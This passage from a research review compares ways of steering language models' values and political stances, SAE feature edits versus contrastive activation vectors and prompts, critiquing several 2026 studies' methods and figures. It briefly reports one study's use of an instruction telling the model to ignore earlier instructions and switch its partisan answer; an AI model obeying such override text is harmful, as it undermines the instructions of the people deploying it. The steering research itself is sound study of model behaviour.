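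Oddly, the pro-life feature raised anti-immigration choices by 21.6 points, while the feature for immigrants taking jobs raised them by only 3.9. Anthropic suggests that the concepts behind the features may be correlated. That is plausible, because opposition to abortion and to immigration often go together in American politics, and a model trained on American text could have learned the link. It would also explain why the left-wing feature moved both attitudes in the expected direction. The immigration feature may have had a small effect because it tracks a topic and not a stance, since articles that rebut the claim about jobs cover the same topic. The 3.9-point change may also be little more than noise, since there were only ten sampled answers per question.

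A feature for political neutrality raised anti-abortion choices from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic takes as a sign of neutrality. But if the questions had two options, a model that guessed would also choose the anti-abortion answer about 50% of the time. The model's nearly normal accuracy on MMLU at these strengths makes it unlikely that it was guessing throughout, but doesn't show that it weighed the two sides evenly. The same feature raised anti-immigration choices by 24 percentage points.

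Durmus and colleagues then tested whether telling the model what to think would work as well. They wrote five instructions on each topic, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. The model chose the anti-abortion answer 83% of the time when told to be generally opposed to abortion, and 12.8% of the time when told to be generally supportive of abortion rights. When told to be strongly against abortion, it chose that answer only 68% of the time. The table compares the features with the most effective pair of instructions on each topic. Changes are in percentage points.

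| Edit | Anti-abortion choices | Anti-immigration choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life feature, −5 to 5 | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing ideologies feature, −5 to 5 | −47 | about −25 |
| Political neutrality feature, −5 to 5 | +18 | +24 |
| Immigrants-taking-jobs feature, −5 to 5 | not reported in the text | +3.9 |
| Instruction: from generally for abortion rights to generally against | +70.2 | +35.2 |
| Instruction: from generally for immigration to strongly against | +21.4 | +50.9 |

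The instructions shifted the attitudes they targeted more than any feature did, but they also shifted other attitudes. Changing the model's instructions on abortion moved its answers on immigration half as far as its answers on abortion. For the pro-life feature, the proportion was 43%. By this rough measure, one feature was about as specific as a few sentences of instruction, but less powerful. Anthropic also judged the two comparable, but warned that its experiments with prompts were limited. These spillovers look less like a defect of SAE features, since much of the effect appears even when nobody edits the model's activations.

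The researchers measured social bias with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. The bias score rises as the model's answers follow stereotypes. Turning up "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The feature therefore increased the bias its label names, and its largest reported effect was on age bias, which the label doesn't mention. The nurse example suggests that gender bias rose because the feature makes the model focus on gender, and what the model writes about gender includes the stereotype.

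Two other features, "Neutrality and Impartiality" and "Multiple Perspectives", did better, tending to lower the bias score in all nine of BBQ's categories. At strength 5, "Multiple Perspectives" lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% compared with no steering, but it lowered the overall score by only about 3%. It did not reduce accuracy on BBQ, whereas the neutrality feature reduced it slightly. That loss would make sense if the neutrality feature made the model more likely to say that it can't tell. Such answers make a model look less biased whether or not a question contains enough information to settle the answer, but they are wrong when it does.

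Anthropic did not compare these results with contrastive vectors. It also did not report results for random directions of the same length, so it is hard to say how much of the spillover any change of that size would cause. It tested only 29 features from a dictionary of 34 million, on five evaluations.

### Features found at the words "your values"

Kang and colleagues worked with two much smaller models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, and chose features without using labels. They prompted the model to answer a question "according to your values", took the 25 SAE features most active on the tokens "your values", and multiplied each feature's value by 100, one feature at a time. Templeton and colleagues had got nonsense from Claude at about 100 times a feature's maximum, but they edited every token, whereas Kang and colleagues edited only the words "your values" in the prompt.

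Choosing a feature this way doesn't show which value it will move, so the researchers had to find out by experiment. They measured 17 values from ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaire items, keeping only values with more than 20 questions. The list includes achievement, empathy, religiousness, social cynicism and even anxiety disorder, and few of these are among Schwartz's ten values. The model wrote a short thought about a question such as "Should I always be a happy person?" and then answered yes or no. A value's score was the average over its questions, with each answer counted as +1 if it agreed with the value, −1 if it went against it and 0 if the model was unsure. The questionnaire therefore measures how far the model endorses each value on its own, but it doesn't directly measure priority because the model never has to choose between two values.

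A model answering in a single voice gives too little variation to study how values move together. Kang and colleagues therefore made up 125 people, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, and had the model answer as each of them. They set 25 roles aside for testing. They applied all 25 feature edits to each of the other 100 roles and to a condition with no role, which gave 2,525 records of 17 scores each.

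They used these records to map the values as a causal graph, in which arrows mark influences. Their method, the Peter-Clark algorithm, starts by linking every value to every other. It then removes the link between any two values that are statistically independent, either outright or when some of the other values are held fixed. For example, it removes the link between achievement and resilience if they rise together only because both follow positive coping. Finally, it uses the pattern of the remaining links to infer the direction of influence.

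In its standard form, this algorithm assumes that no unrecorded factor affects two values at once. An edited feature or a fictional job could easily affect two values, so an arrow from one value to another may mean only that the same edits tend to change both. This hardly matters for forecasting side effects, but it weakens the claim that the graph shows how the model's values cause one another.

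Kang and colleagues tested the forecasts on the 25 remaining roles and on questions they had not used to build the graph. Whenever an edit changed one value, they checked which others changed too.

| Model and edit | Values downstream of the target in the graph that changed | Other values that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, single feature | 57% | 51% |
| Gemma, role prompt | 69% | 56% |
| Llama, single feature | 74% | 46% |
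| Llama, role prompt | 57% | 47% |

The graph for Llama was useful for predicting what a feature would do. The graph for Gemma was barely useful, since the values it linked to the target changed only slightly more often than the other values. The reference map that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory did worse than either graph. In all four conditions, values that should have changed according to the map changed less often than values that should have stayed the same. For single features in Gemma, the rates were 43% and 53%.

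The last column matters most for anyone who wants to change one value without changing the others. When a feature edit changed its target value, each value that should have stayed the same still changed about half the time. Some of this is probably noise. Each test used only 30% of a value's questions, sometimes as few as six or seven, and any difference in the average counted as a change, so one flipped answer was enough. Repeated runs without any edit would show how much of the change is noise.

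Kang and colleagues nevertheless describe features as the more precise tool. They report that role prompts steered an average of 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while features steered only 4.3 and 4.2. These averages are hard to reconcile with the table. If every feature moved about four of the 17 values, a feature that had moved one value would move each of the others only about a fifth of the time. The averages and the table would be consistent if a few features move many values and the rest move hardly any, or if the averages count only the values that an edit reaches directly. On the table's measure, features outperform role prompts by five percentage points in Gemma and one in Llama.

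More encouragingly, when a feature changed several answers about the same value, about four in five of the changes went the same way. A simple bias towards "yes" can't explain one of the researchers' examples, in which a single feature changed the model's answers to both "Should I continue until everything is perfect?" and "Should I hang around doing nothing?". One answer switched from yes to no and the other from no to yes, so both changes moved the achievement score in the same direction.

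They also checked whether a feature's effect on a value carried over from the training roles to the test roles. For each pair of a feature and a value, they recorded the shares of roles in which the value rose, fell or stayed the same, and computed the cosine similarity between the training and test shares. Most features averaged between about 0.8 and 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions. However, the similarity can be high even when the effect reverses. If a feature raises a value in 20% of training roles, lowers it in 20% of test roles and leaves it unchanged in the rest, the similarity is 0.94. The measure is therefore informative only for features that move a value in most roles.

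Kang and colleagues compared each value's most effective features with an instruction that defined the value and described the model as inclined or not inclined towards it. In Gemma the features were better at raising values and the instructions better at lowering them, and in Llama it was the other way round. As in Anthropic's study, the comparison did not include contrastive vectors.

### The same features before and after alignment training

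Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT are all fully trained assistants. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and behave in ways people prefer, a stage often called alignment training. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, steered the same features in Llama 3.1 8B before and after that stage.

She trained a linear probe to tell Republican from Democratic tweets, using the instruction-tuned model's layer 18 activations on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given one tweet from each party, the probe ranks the Republican one as more Republican about 93% of the time. A text's partisan score is the value of its activation along the probe's direction, which is positive for Republican-sounding text and negative for Democratic-sounding text.

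Tam also trained an SAE with 32,768 features on the tweets, allowing only 64 to be active at once. She ranked the features by how much they helped predict the author's party, then read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the top features. Five had recognisable political content, and she calls these policy features. One is active on attacks on the Biden administration and another on progressive advocacy, and for each of these two, all 30 tweets leaned towards one party. Other features seemed to track register, meaning style rather than content. The clearest example is active on numbered lists, cited statistics and formal investigative language, whatever the subject.

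She then gave both models 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The five policy features were occasionally active in the base model but stayed at zero on every prompt in the instruction-tuned model, which used only 244 features in total, compared with 706 in the base model. The register feature for formal discourse was the largest contributor to the instruction-tuned model's partisan score on 83 of the 84 prompts. That model's scores were nearly all slightly Republican, although its text was even-handed. Tam concludes that the apparent lean comes mostly from the tweets she used to train the SAE and partly from style, since Republicans wrote most of the formal tweets and an assistant also writes formally.

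Tam steered the models on 12 prompts by scaling the decoder directions of two policy features and three register features to length 1 and adding them at layer 18 with strengths of −6, −3, 3 and 6. The anti-Biden feature at strength 6 made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", and the progressive feature made it call them "not only a moral imperative, but also a strategic necessity". With either feature, the instruction-tuned model described what the programmes "are designed to promote". Steering changed neither model's advice on cooking steak. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan directions in place but cuts the connection between them and what the model writes.

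The experiment is suggestive, but its evidence that features change the base model's stances is limited. Without steering, the base model already wrote that diversity programmes are "not only a good idea, they are the law", and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". With the progressive feature, it expressed similar views and added detail about the Hyde Amendment, which restricts federal funding for abortion. In Tam's printed examples, only the anti-Biden feature clearly reversed a stance. She relied on such examples instead of having a judge score the text, so there is no estimate of how often a feature changed the base model's stance or left the instruction-tuned model's unchanged.

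Tam reports that at strength 6 the anti-Biden feature raised the partisan score by 1.46, the progressive feature lowered it by 1.28, and the probe's own direction raised it by 12. The shifts are identical in the two models because adding a fixed vector changes the score along a fixed direction by the same amount in any model. Tam takes the match to show that steering still moves the representation after alignment training and that only the text fails to follow, but the figures don't show how either model processes the edit.

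Some stronger or broader edits at that layer could overcome the instruction-tuned model's neutrality. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam had already steered the model along the whole probe direction, with pushes of 15 to 30% of the activation's length. It then completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage after a leftward push and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a rightward one. But the effect did not always match the direction of the push. Pushes both left and right led the model to oppose repealing Obamacare, and a leftward push made it call adding seats to the Supreme Court a "grave threat" to democracy, a quote it falsely attributed to Barack Obama.

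Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found the opposite effect of training in the same pair of Llama models. They steered with contrastive vectors for five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, and measured the change on a moral questionnaire. At the same relative steering strength, the instruction-tuned model's answers moved more than three times as far as the base model's (slopes of 1.42 and 0.41). In the four pairs of Qwen models they tested, training reduced the effect of steering by a factor of two to four, so the result depends on the model as well.

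The two Llama studies used different methods and targeted different values, but the test format probably also explains part of the difference in their results. On a questionnaire the model has to give a rating, while an open prompt lets it set out arguments on both sides, as alignment training teaches it to do on political subjects. Tam uses the same distinction to explain why other researchers find left-leaning answers in models whose open-ended text looks balanced to her. If she is right, alignment training has changed how the model talks about politics more than which option it picks when it has to choose. Anthropic measured its 50-point shift in anti-abortion choices on forced-choice questions, so the shift may not carry over to what Claude would write if a user asked for its thoughts on abortion.

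### How far a feature's effect can be predicted

In Anthropic's results, a feature's label predicted the direction of its effect when the label named a side. The pro-life feature made answers more anti-abortion, and the left-wing feature made them less anti-abortion. Labels that named a subject or a disputed claim, such as gender bias awareness or immigrants taking jobs, predicted the direction poorly. This pattern was noticed after the fact in a handful of features. Tam's policy features also seemed to represent one side of an issue, but turning them up had no clear effect on the instruction-tuned model's stance.

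*ScopeSAE* (2026) tests more systematically whether turning a feature up or down shifts the output in the expected direction. Using a public dataset of human preferences, the researchers identified features that are more active on helpful replies and features that are more active on harmful ones. They turned each kind up and down and counted how often the output shifted as expected. With an SAE of their own design, the edited model's win rate was about 63% in the two conditions where it should have been high and about 35% in the two where it should have been low. The other SAEs they tested failed to show the expected difference in at least one direction, so the sign of the effect was unreliable with an ordinary SAE. If 50% means no effect, even the best result is a modest shift.

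Choosing features by their measured effect works better than choosing them by label. Kang and colleagues found that for most of their 17 values, at least one of 25 candidate features pushed in the desired direction, and the effect usually held for new roles and new questions. A researcher who tests candidates on the model and in the format she plans to use can therefore expect to find a feature that changes a given attitude, but it will probably change others too. In Claude, the pro-life feature moved answers on immigration almost half as far as answers on abortion. In the smaller models, an edit that changed one value also changed a given unrelated value about half the time.

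## How well do contrastive vectors move values?

Contrastive vectors can change which values a model's advice expresses about as much as naming those values in the prompt. The best evidence is one 2026 study of a model with 8 billion parameters. Other work from the same year shows that a vector's apparent effect on values can come from something else, such as a preference for one answer letter.

### Steering advice toward one person's priorities

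Poole and Jahanbakhsh wanted a model's advice to reflect the priorities of the person asking. From 959 Americans' answers to a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas, each with two values in conflict. A hypothetical example is choosing between a promotion in another city and staying near a sick parent. The prompt told the model to recommend one side.

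Poole and Jahanbakhsh built each value's vector from about 137 pairs of short answers, with the argument for the opposing side as the negative example. They used the main direction of the differences between the pairs, a small departure from difference-in-means. For each dilemma, they chose the two relevant values that mattered most to the user and added their vectors to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each over six middle layers. They tuned the strength and layers on 132 dilemmas and tested on another 132, which gave 20,064 answers per method.

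GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The researchers computed the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's own scores, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. GPT-4o also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the answer's reasons supported its recommendation.

| Method | Rank correlation with the user's values | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
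| Vectors | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Prompt naming the values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Vectors and prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuning and prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The prompt had an advantage, because it also named up to two values that the user cared less about. In a smaller test without that clause, its correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, which is below the vectors' 0.336. So the vectors and the prompt were about equally effective, but the vectors reduced quality more. Combining them worked better than either alone but reduced quality even further.

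A gain of 0.2 in rank correlation may be hard for a reader to notice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate answers written with and without the prompt. The prompt raised ratings of the targeted values by 0.19 points on the six-point scale and hardly changed ratings of the other values. Nobody rated the vector-steered answers this way, but the vectors moved the automatic measure slightly less than the prompt did, so their visible effect is probably also small.

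The gains were uneven, and self-enhancement values such as power and achievement were the hardest to steer toward. Among users grouped by their top value, the vectors raised the correlation from −0.04 to 0.15 for the worst-served group and from 0.19 to 0.47 for the best-served. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect the model's cautious, prosocial training works against self-enhancement. They also think the quality judge may score such advice low regardless of its logic. People rated the fine-tuned answers 3.88 and the judge rated them 3.41, so the judge may also overstate how much steering lowers quality.

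Because each dilemma forces a trade-off, this design comes closer to measuring priority than a questionnaire does. But the rater scored which values an answer expressed, not which side it recommended. A steered model could still advise the person to take the promotion but now justify it as a way to provide for the family. The result shows that vectors reorder the values in the model's reasoning, but not that they change its advice.

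### What else ends up in the vector

Simple arithmetic shows how much of an accidental difference between the two sets of examples ends up in the vector. Suppose that each property $k$ of a text, such as a value, a warm tone or a particular answer letter, adds its own direction $u_k$ to the activation. Let $p_k^+$ be the share of positive examples with the property and $p_k^-$ the share of negative examples. Subtracting the two averages gives approximately

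$$v \approx \sum_k (p_k^+ - p_k^-)\,u_k$$

A property that is equally common in both sets cancels out. Every other property stays in the vector, in proportion to the gap.

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for benevolence. All 100 of her positive examples express it and none of her 100 negative examples do, so benevolence has a weight of 1. But 80 of the positive examples and 30 of the negative ones have a warm tone, so warmth has a weight of 0.5. Length has a weight of 0.2 because 60 of the positive examples and 40 of the negative ones are long. If she adds the vector with a multiplier of 4, she adds 4 units of benevolence, 2 of warmth and 0.8 of length. A judge who takes a warm tone as a sign of benevolence will overstate the change in values.

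Collecting more examples doesn't solve this. With 10,000 per set, the random differences shrink, but the weight on warmth is still 0.5. She has to match the sets on warmth or measure how much of the effect warmth explains.

A placebo vector, built from two sets of text that differ only in tone, can test whether the original vector moved values or just tone. The sets could be warm and curt versions of the same neutral advice. If adding the placebo raises the benevolence score almost as much as the original vector did, the original result was mostly due to tone. A random vector of the same length shows how far any push of that size moves the score. If adding a benevolence vector raises the score, subtracting it should lower the score. Changing how the model gives its answer while keeping the vector the same is the best way to detect a vector that encodes an answer letter.

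### Does the effect follow the meaning or the letter?

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran this last check in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, using NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in particular situations as taboo, normal or expected. In the examples used to build the vectors, A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Each pair described the same behaviour in the same setting, but with a condition that changed its label. To build a vector from taboo to expected, they took the activations just before the model gave its answer and subtracted those for the taboo cases from those for the expected cases.

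They then kept the vector, its layer and its strength fixed and changed which letter stood for each label in the test questions. If A now stands for expected, a vector that encodes expected behaviour should push the model toward A, while one that encodes the letter should still push it toward C.

The results are averages over four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length. With the original letters, steering raised the log odds of the target answer over the opposing one by 4.63, which multiplies the odds by about 100. Under the five other letter assignments, the push toward the old letters was still 3.00 to 4.13. The push toward the right meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18 and averaged about 0.3, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. In two of the five cases, the vector pushed the model away from the label it was supposed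 to favour. An evaluation that used only the original letters would have reported a large shift in the model's view of social norms.

Gao and colleagues then split the vector into the part along the few activation directions that most affect the choice between letters, and the rest. The first part had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the push toward the old letters, while the rest produced about 1%. Removing the first part didn't make the vector's effect follow the meaning any better, so the vector had apparently captured little else that mattered for the answer. Computing the vector at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, removed 98% of the letter effect.

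Vectors don't always behave this way. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels everyday actions as bad, ok or good, the vectors followed the meaning under all five new assignments. One of the four models, Qwen, followed the meaning more than the letter on NormBank when the researchers also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with other letters or numbers. So nobody can tell in advance whether a given vector has this flaw.

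The NormBank setup was close to a worst case because each label kept the same letter in every example, so the letters could not cancel out. Value questionnaires can have the same problem because their scales rarely change. If 6 always means "very much like me", a vector built from high and low ratings may partly be a vector for writing "6".

Multiple-choice and open-ended tests of the same vector can also give different results. Gao and colleagues retested the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues published for two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly raised the multiple-choice score but didn't increase refusals in open-ended answers. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the multiple-choice score fell slightly while the open-ended score rose by 1.11 points. Three models scored the open-ended answers, and their scores closely matched people's on a sample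 of 180.

### One pair of sentences against a persona

In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) used activation addition, the one-pair method of Turner and colleagues. They gave six open models a Norwegian questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They had answers from 1,282 Norwegians for comparison.

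Three of the six models failed the questionnaire's two attention checks, even though their average scores looked close to human ones. Those models mostly gave similar answers to every item, and answers near the middle of the scale resemble a human average.

For the models that passed, a short persona reduced the distance between a model's scores and the Norwegian average by 44 to 77%, on a measure that accounts for how much Norwegians differ from one another. The persona described an adult Norwegian with a moral outlook typical of the country and didn't mention any of the five foundations. The vectors did much worse. Andersen and Dichas built one vector from a sentence about loyalty and a sentence about betrayal, and added it at layer 15 with a strength of 5. The table shows how it changed the scores of Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which can range from 6 to 36.

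| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Loyalty vector added | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Loyalty vector subtracted | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

Adding the vector raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it raised authority by more than 8. Some spread to other values is reasonable, since Norwegians who score high on loyalty also tend to score high on authority and purity. But subtracting the vector, which should have lowered loyalty, raised it by one point. Both adding and subtracting the vector mainly brought the five scores closer together. In two Qwen models, the differences between the scores almost disappeared.

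Subtracting the vector also moved Gemma's profile much closer to the Norwegian average, reducing the squared distance from 5.42 to 1.87. But it made the model distinguish less between moral concerns and moved loyalty in the wrong direction, so the distance alone would make the edit look more successful than it was.

The comparison puts contrastive vectors at a disadvantage. Andersen and Dichas chose the steering strength on a model that had failed the attention check, tried only one layer, and didn't ensure that the two sentences in each pair differed only in moral content. "Loyalty" and "betrayal" also differ in sentiment, and a vector that makes the model more positive about everything would push all the scores the same way. They also tested the steered models only with the usual scale, even though reversing it had cut one unsteered model's pass rate on the attention check from 99% to about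 30%. The study is good evidence against one-pair vectors on questionnaires, but weak evidence about vectors built from hundreds of matched pairs.

### Spillover between values

Vectors built from many examples can still share a component, so steering toward one value also moves others. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) studied this with questions about climate change in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They merged twelve values, drawn partly from Schwartz and moral foundations theory, into four: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations. They built a vector for each by subtracting a model's average activation without a persona from its average when a persona prompt told it to emphasise that value.

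In Llama 3.2 3B, the four vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.54 to 0.87. Their shared component drew almost equally on all four, so it doesn't represent any one of them. Pan and colleagues call it a generic "be opinionated" mode. It probably results from the choice of negative examples. All four positive sets came from a persona with strong commitments and all four negative sets from a neutral model, so each subtraction includes the difference between having a strong view and having none. Poole and Jahanbakhsh mostly avoided this by using an argument for a competing value as the negative example.

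Pan and colleagues' correction subtracts the overlap in advance. Let $d_j$ be the vector for value $j$, scaled to length 1, and let $G$ be the table of the vectors' dot products, $G_{jk} = d_j \cdot d_k$. If the researcher adds the vectors with strengths $\alpha_k$, the activation moves along $d_j$ by

$$\sum_k G_{jk}\,\alpha_k$$

To move it by the amounts $w_j$ that she wants, she sets $\alpha = G^{-1}w$.

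The vectors for social justice and future generations have a cosine of 0.87, so adding one unit of the first also moves the activation 0.87 units along the second. To correct for this, considering only these two vectors, she adds 4.11 units of the social justice vector and subtracts 3.58 units of the other. This moves the activation $4.11 - 3.58 \times 0.87 = 1$ unit along the first and $4.11 \times 0.87 - 3.58 = 0$ units along the second. But the combined edit is about twice as long as a single unit vector, and much of it points in directions that neither original vector emphasised. The correction controls movement along the vectors exactly, but it doesn't guarantee any particular effect on the text.

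To test how steering affects written answers, Pan and colleagues steered toward one value at a time on 200 questions. For each question, a judge model picked whichever of the steered and unsteered answers emphasised a given value more. If steering had no effect, the steered answer would be picked 50% of the time.

| Edit | Steered answer emphasises the target more | Steered answer emphasises other values more |
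|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Difference-in-means, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% |
| Principal component | 53.3% | 49.6% |
| Principal component, corrected | 57.5% | 49.5% |

The uncorrected vectors barely moved the target value and left the other values at about 50%, meaning no change on average. Pan and colleagues describe these vectors as increasing emphasis on all values alike, but their table shows weak steering more clearly than it shows spillover. The average could still hide some values rising while others fell.

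For difference-in-means, the net effect (the target figure minus the figure for the other values) rose from 5.9 to 14.0 points. Only 1.6 points of that increase came from the target. The rest came from the other values falling below their level in unsteered answers, which is an off-target effect in the opposite direction. Some displacement is natural in answers of at most 256 tokens, and a user who wants one value to take priority may even welcome it. A user who wants the others left alone would do better with the corrected principal component, which moved the target slightly more and did not move the others.

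The correction matters more when there are more values to separate. With vectors for eight or ten values, the net effect of uncorrected steering was about −3.5 points, so the other values rose more than the target. With the correction, the net effect stayed positive, at 9.0 points for eight values and 6.7 for ten. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correction raised the net effect of difference-in-means only from 1.0 to 3.4 points on 100 questions, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge is too few to rank the methods reliably.

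Instructing the 3B model to emphasise the target value gave a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from the corrected vector's 14.0. Combining the two gave 27.7. The personas also worked better as prompts than as sources of vectors. As prompts on 20 questions, each persona raised its own value by 2.2 points on average on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the others. So the model could separate the four values when prompted with the personas, but the average activation difference mostly preserved what the personas had in common.

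The judge measured what the model emphasized rather than the positions it took. For example, when asked how pollution in Los Angeles compares with the 1970s, the corrected model kept the statistics and added a passage on low-income and minority residents. The same kind of shift might change the model's answers to questions that call for a decision, but the study didn't test that.

### Coherent structure or shortcuts?

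If vectors capture values instead of incidental differences, vectors for related values should be similar and vectors for conflicting values should point in different directions. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this with about 26,000 questions covering 20 values, the 19 in Schwartz's refined theory plus objectivity. Each question had one answer that expressed a value and one neutral answer.

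They placed the 20 values around a circle, 18 degrees apart, and took the cosine of the angle between two values as the similarity the theory predicts, which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. They then subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one and measured the actual similarity between the vectors for all 190 pairs. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual similarity.

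In the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition scored 0.46. Two newer methods also start from activation differences. SphericalSteer, which rotates the activation toward the target instead of adding a vector, scored 0.40, and ODESteer, which moves it along a path defined by a differential equation, scored 0.27. A method that uses SAE features scored highest, at 0.51. Three methods that train a vector directly for its effect on the output scored between 0.03 and 0.12. Abootorabi and colleagues report that these three steered about as well as the others, and conclude that such methods often rely on shortcuts.

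A "shortcut" is only one explanation for the large difference between the two groups. Many different directions may produce the same answers, and training a vector to change an answer doesn't push it to resemble the vectors for related values. The structure in the other group may also come partly from subject matter. Texts about benevolence and universalism both discuss helping people, so their activations would be similar even if the model had no concept of either value. The model's activations already scored 0.22 without steering, and ODESteer scored only slightly higher. Abootorabi and colleagues also built vectors from paraphrased examples, fresh samples and examples with only one value label, but none of these changes would remove the similarity in subject.

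The reported p-values, as low as $10^{-13}$, also exaggerate the certainty. They match a test that treats the 190 pairs as independent, but the pairs come from only 20 vectors, each appearing in 19 pairs. The correlation of 0.46 is still substantial, though the vectors are far from forming a perfect circle.

The circle appears in the vectors after their average is subtracted. The negative examples are neutral, as in Pan and colleagues' study, so the average probably contains the difference between taking a stand on values and not taking one. A researcher who steers with the original vectors also adds this shared part, and may get a more opinionated model along with the value she wanted.

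Abootorabi and colleagues report that methods whose geometry better matched Schwartz's circle of values also had more human-like side effects, raising compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. But the match weakened after instruction tuning, with the score for contrastive activation addition falling from 0.46 to 0.24. The circle is therefore a weaker guide to side effects in instruction-tuned models, which are the ones people use. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a map based on Schwartz's theory predicted side effects poorly in two such models.

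### Changing the answer a model picks

Questions with fixed answers make it easier to test whether vectors change a model's positions and not only its emphasis. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B known political leanings by training them on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. The training used mixtures of the two parties' answers in the first stage and at least one later stage. The researchers then built a contrastive vector from the model's activations on the two parties' answers and used it to push each copy away from the party it agreed with more. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which steering made a copy switch to the other party's answer, out of those where it had given its own party's answer.

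In copies that stayed neutral through two stages of training, the vector flipped 30% of these answers. An instruction to ignore earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer flipped 58%. In copies that had leaned clearly toward the same party at the first and last stages, the vector flipped only 5 to 8%, and the instruction flipped 1 to 14%. Among copies that ended with the same leaning, those that had started out neutral were generally easier to flip. A vector may therefore change many answers in one model but few in another, even if both models give the same answers before steering.

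These flips are changes of stance and don't measure how the model prioritizes values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's dilemmas require the model to weigh one value against another, so counting which side it recommended before and after steering would test whether its priorities changed.

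## Do contrastive vectors steer better than features in direct comparisons?

In the largest direct comparison, difference-in-means steered a little better than SAE features, and a plain prompt beat both by a wide margin. Later studies got much better results from features by choosing them differently, but most of them didn't rerun the contrastive vectors under the same conditions. Nearly all of these tests measure whether a model brings up a topic or follows a format, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

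### The AXBENCH comparison

The concepts in AXBENCH are labels that Neuronpedia publishes for SAE features. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of layers 10 and 20 in Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 in Gemma 2 9B, both instruction-tuned. Methods that learn from examples got 144 examples per concept. The SAE needed none, because each concept was already the label of one of its features.

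For the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept while the researchers edited its activations. They tried 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each method and concept, and scored the answers to the other five. GPT-4o mini gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), how well it followed the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

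$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer that scores 2 for fluency, 2 for following the instruction and 1 for the concept gets 1.5 overall. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so the averages below include many zeros. If every successful answer scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, an average of 0.165 would mean 11 successes in 100 answers, and 0.894 would mean about 60.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. They report the chance that a method scores a random passage with the concept higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some passages without the concept use a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only match words.

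| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
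| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Difference-in-means and SAE features scored much closer to each other than either did to the prompt. The prompt's score also rose from about 0.7 to 1.07 with the larger model, while the two activation methods scored about the same in both models. The task was easy for prompting, however, because another language model wrote the prompt for each concept and was instructed to make the steered model mention the concept even where it seemed out of place.

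Difference-in-means gets most of its lead from the earlier of the two layers tested in each model. At that layer it scored 0.297 against the features' 0.177 in the small model, and 0.322 against 0.191 in the large one. At the later layer the scores were 0.178 against 0.151 in the small model, and 0.158 against 0.140 in the large one. Difference-in-means beat the feature on 58.7% of concepts overall, counting ties as half a win, and on 52.2% at layer 31 of the larger model. (The paper's text gives the overall figure as 61.6%, but its table gives 58.7%.) If most answers scored zero, ties must have been common, and they pull the win rate towards 50%.

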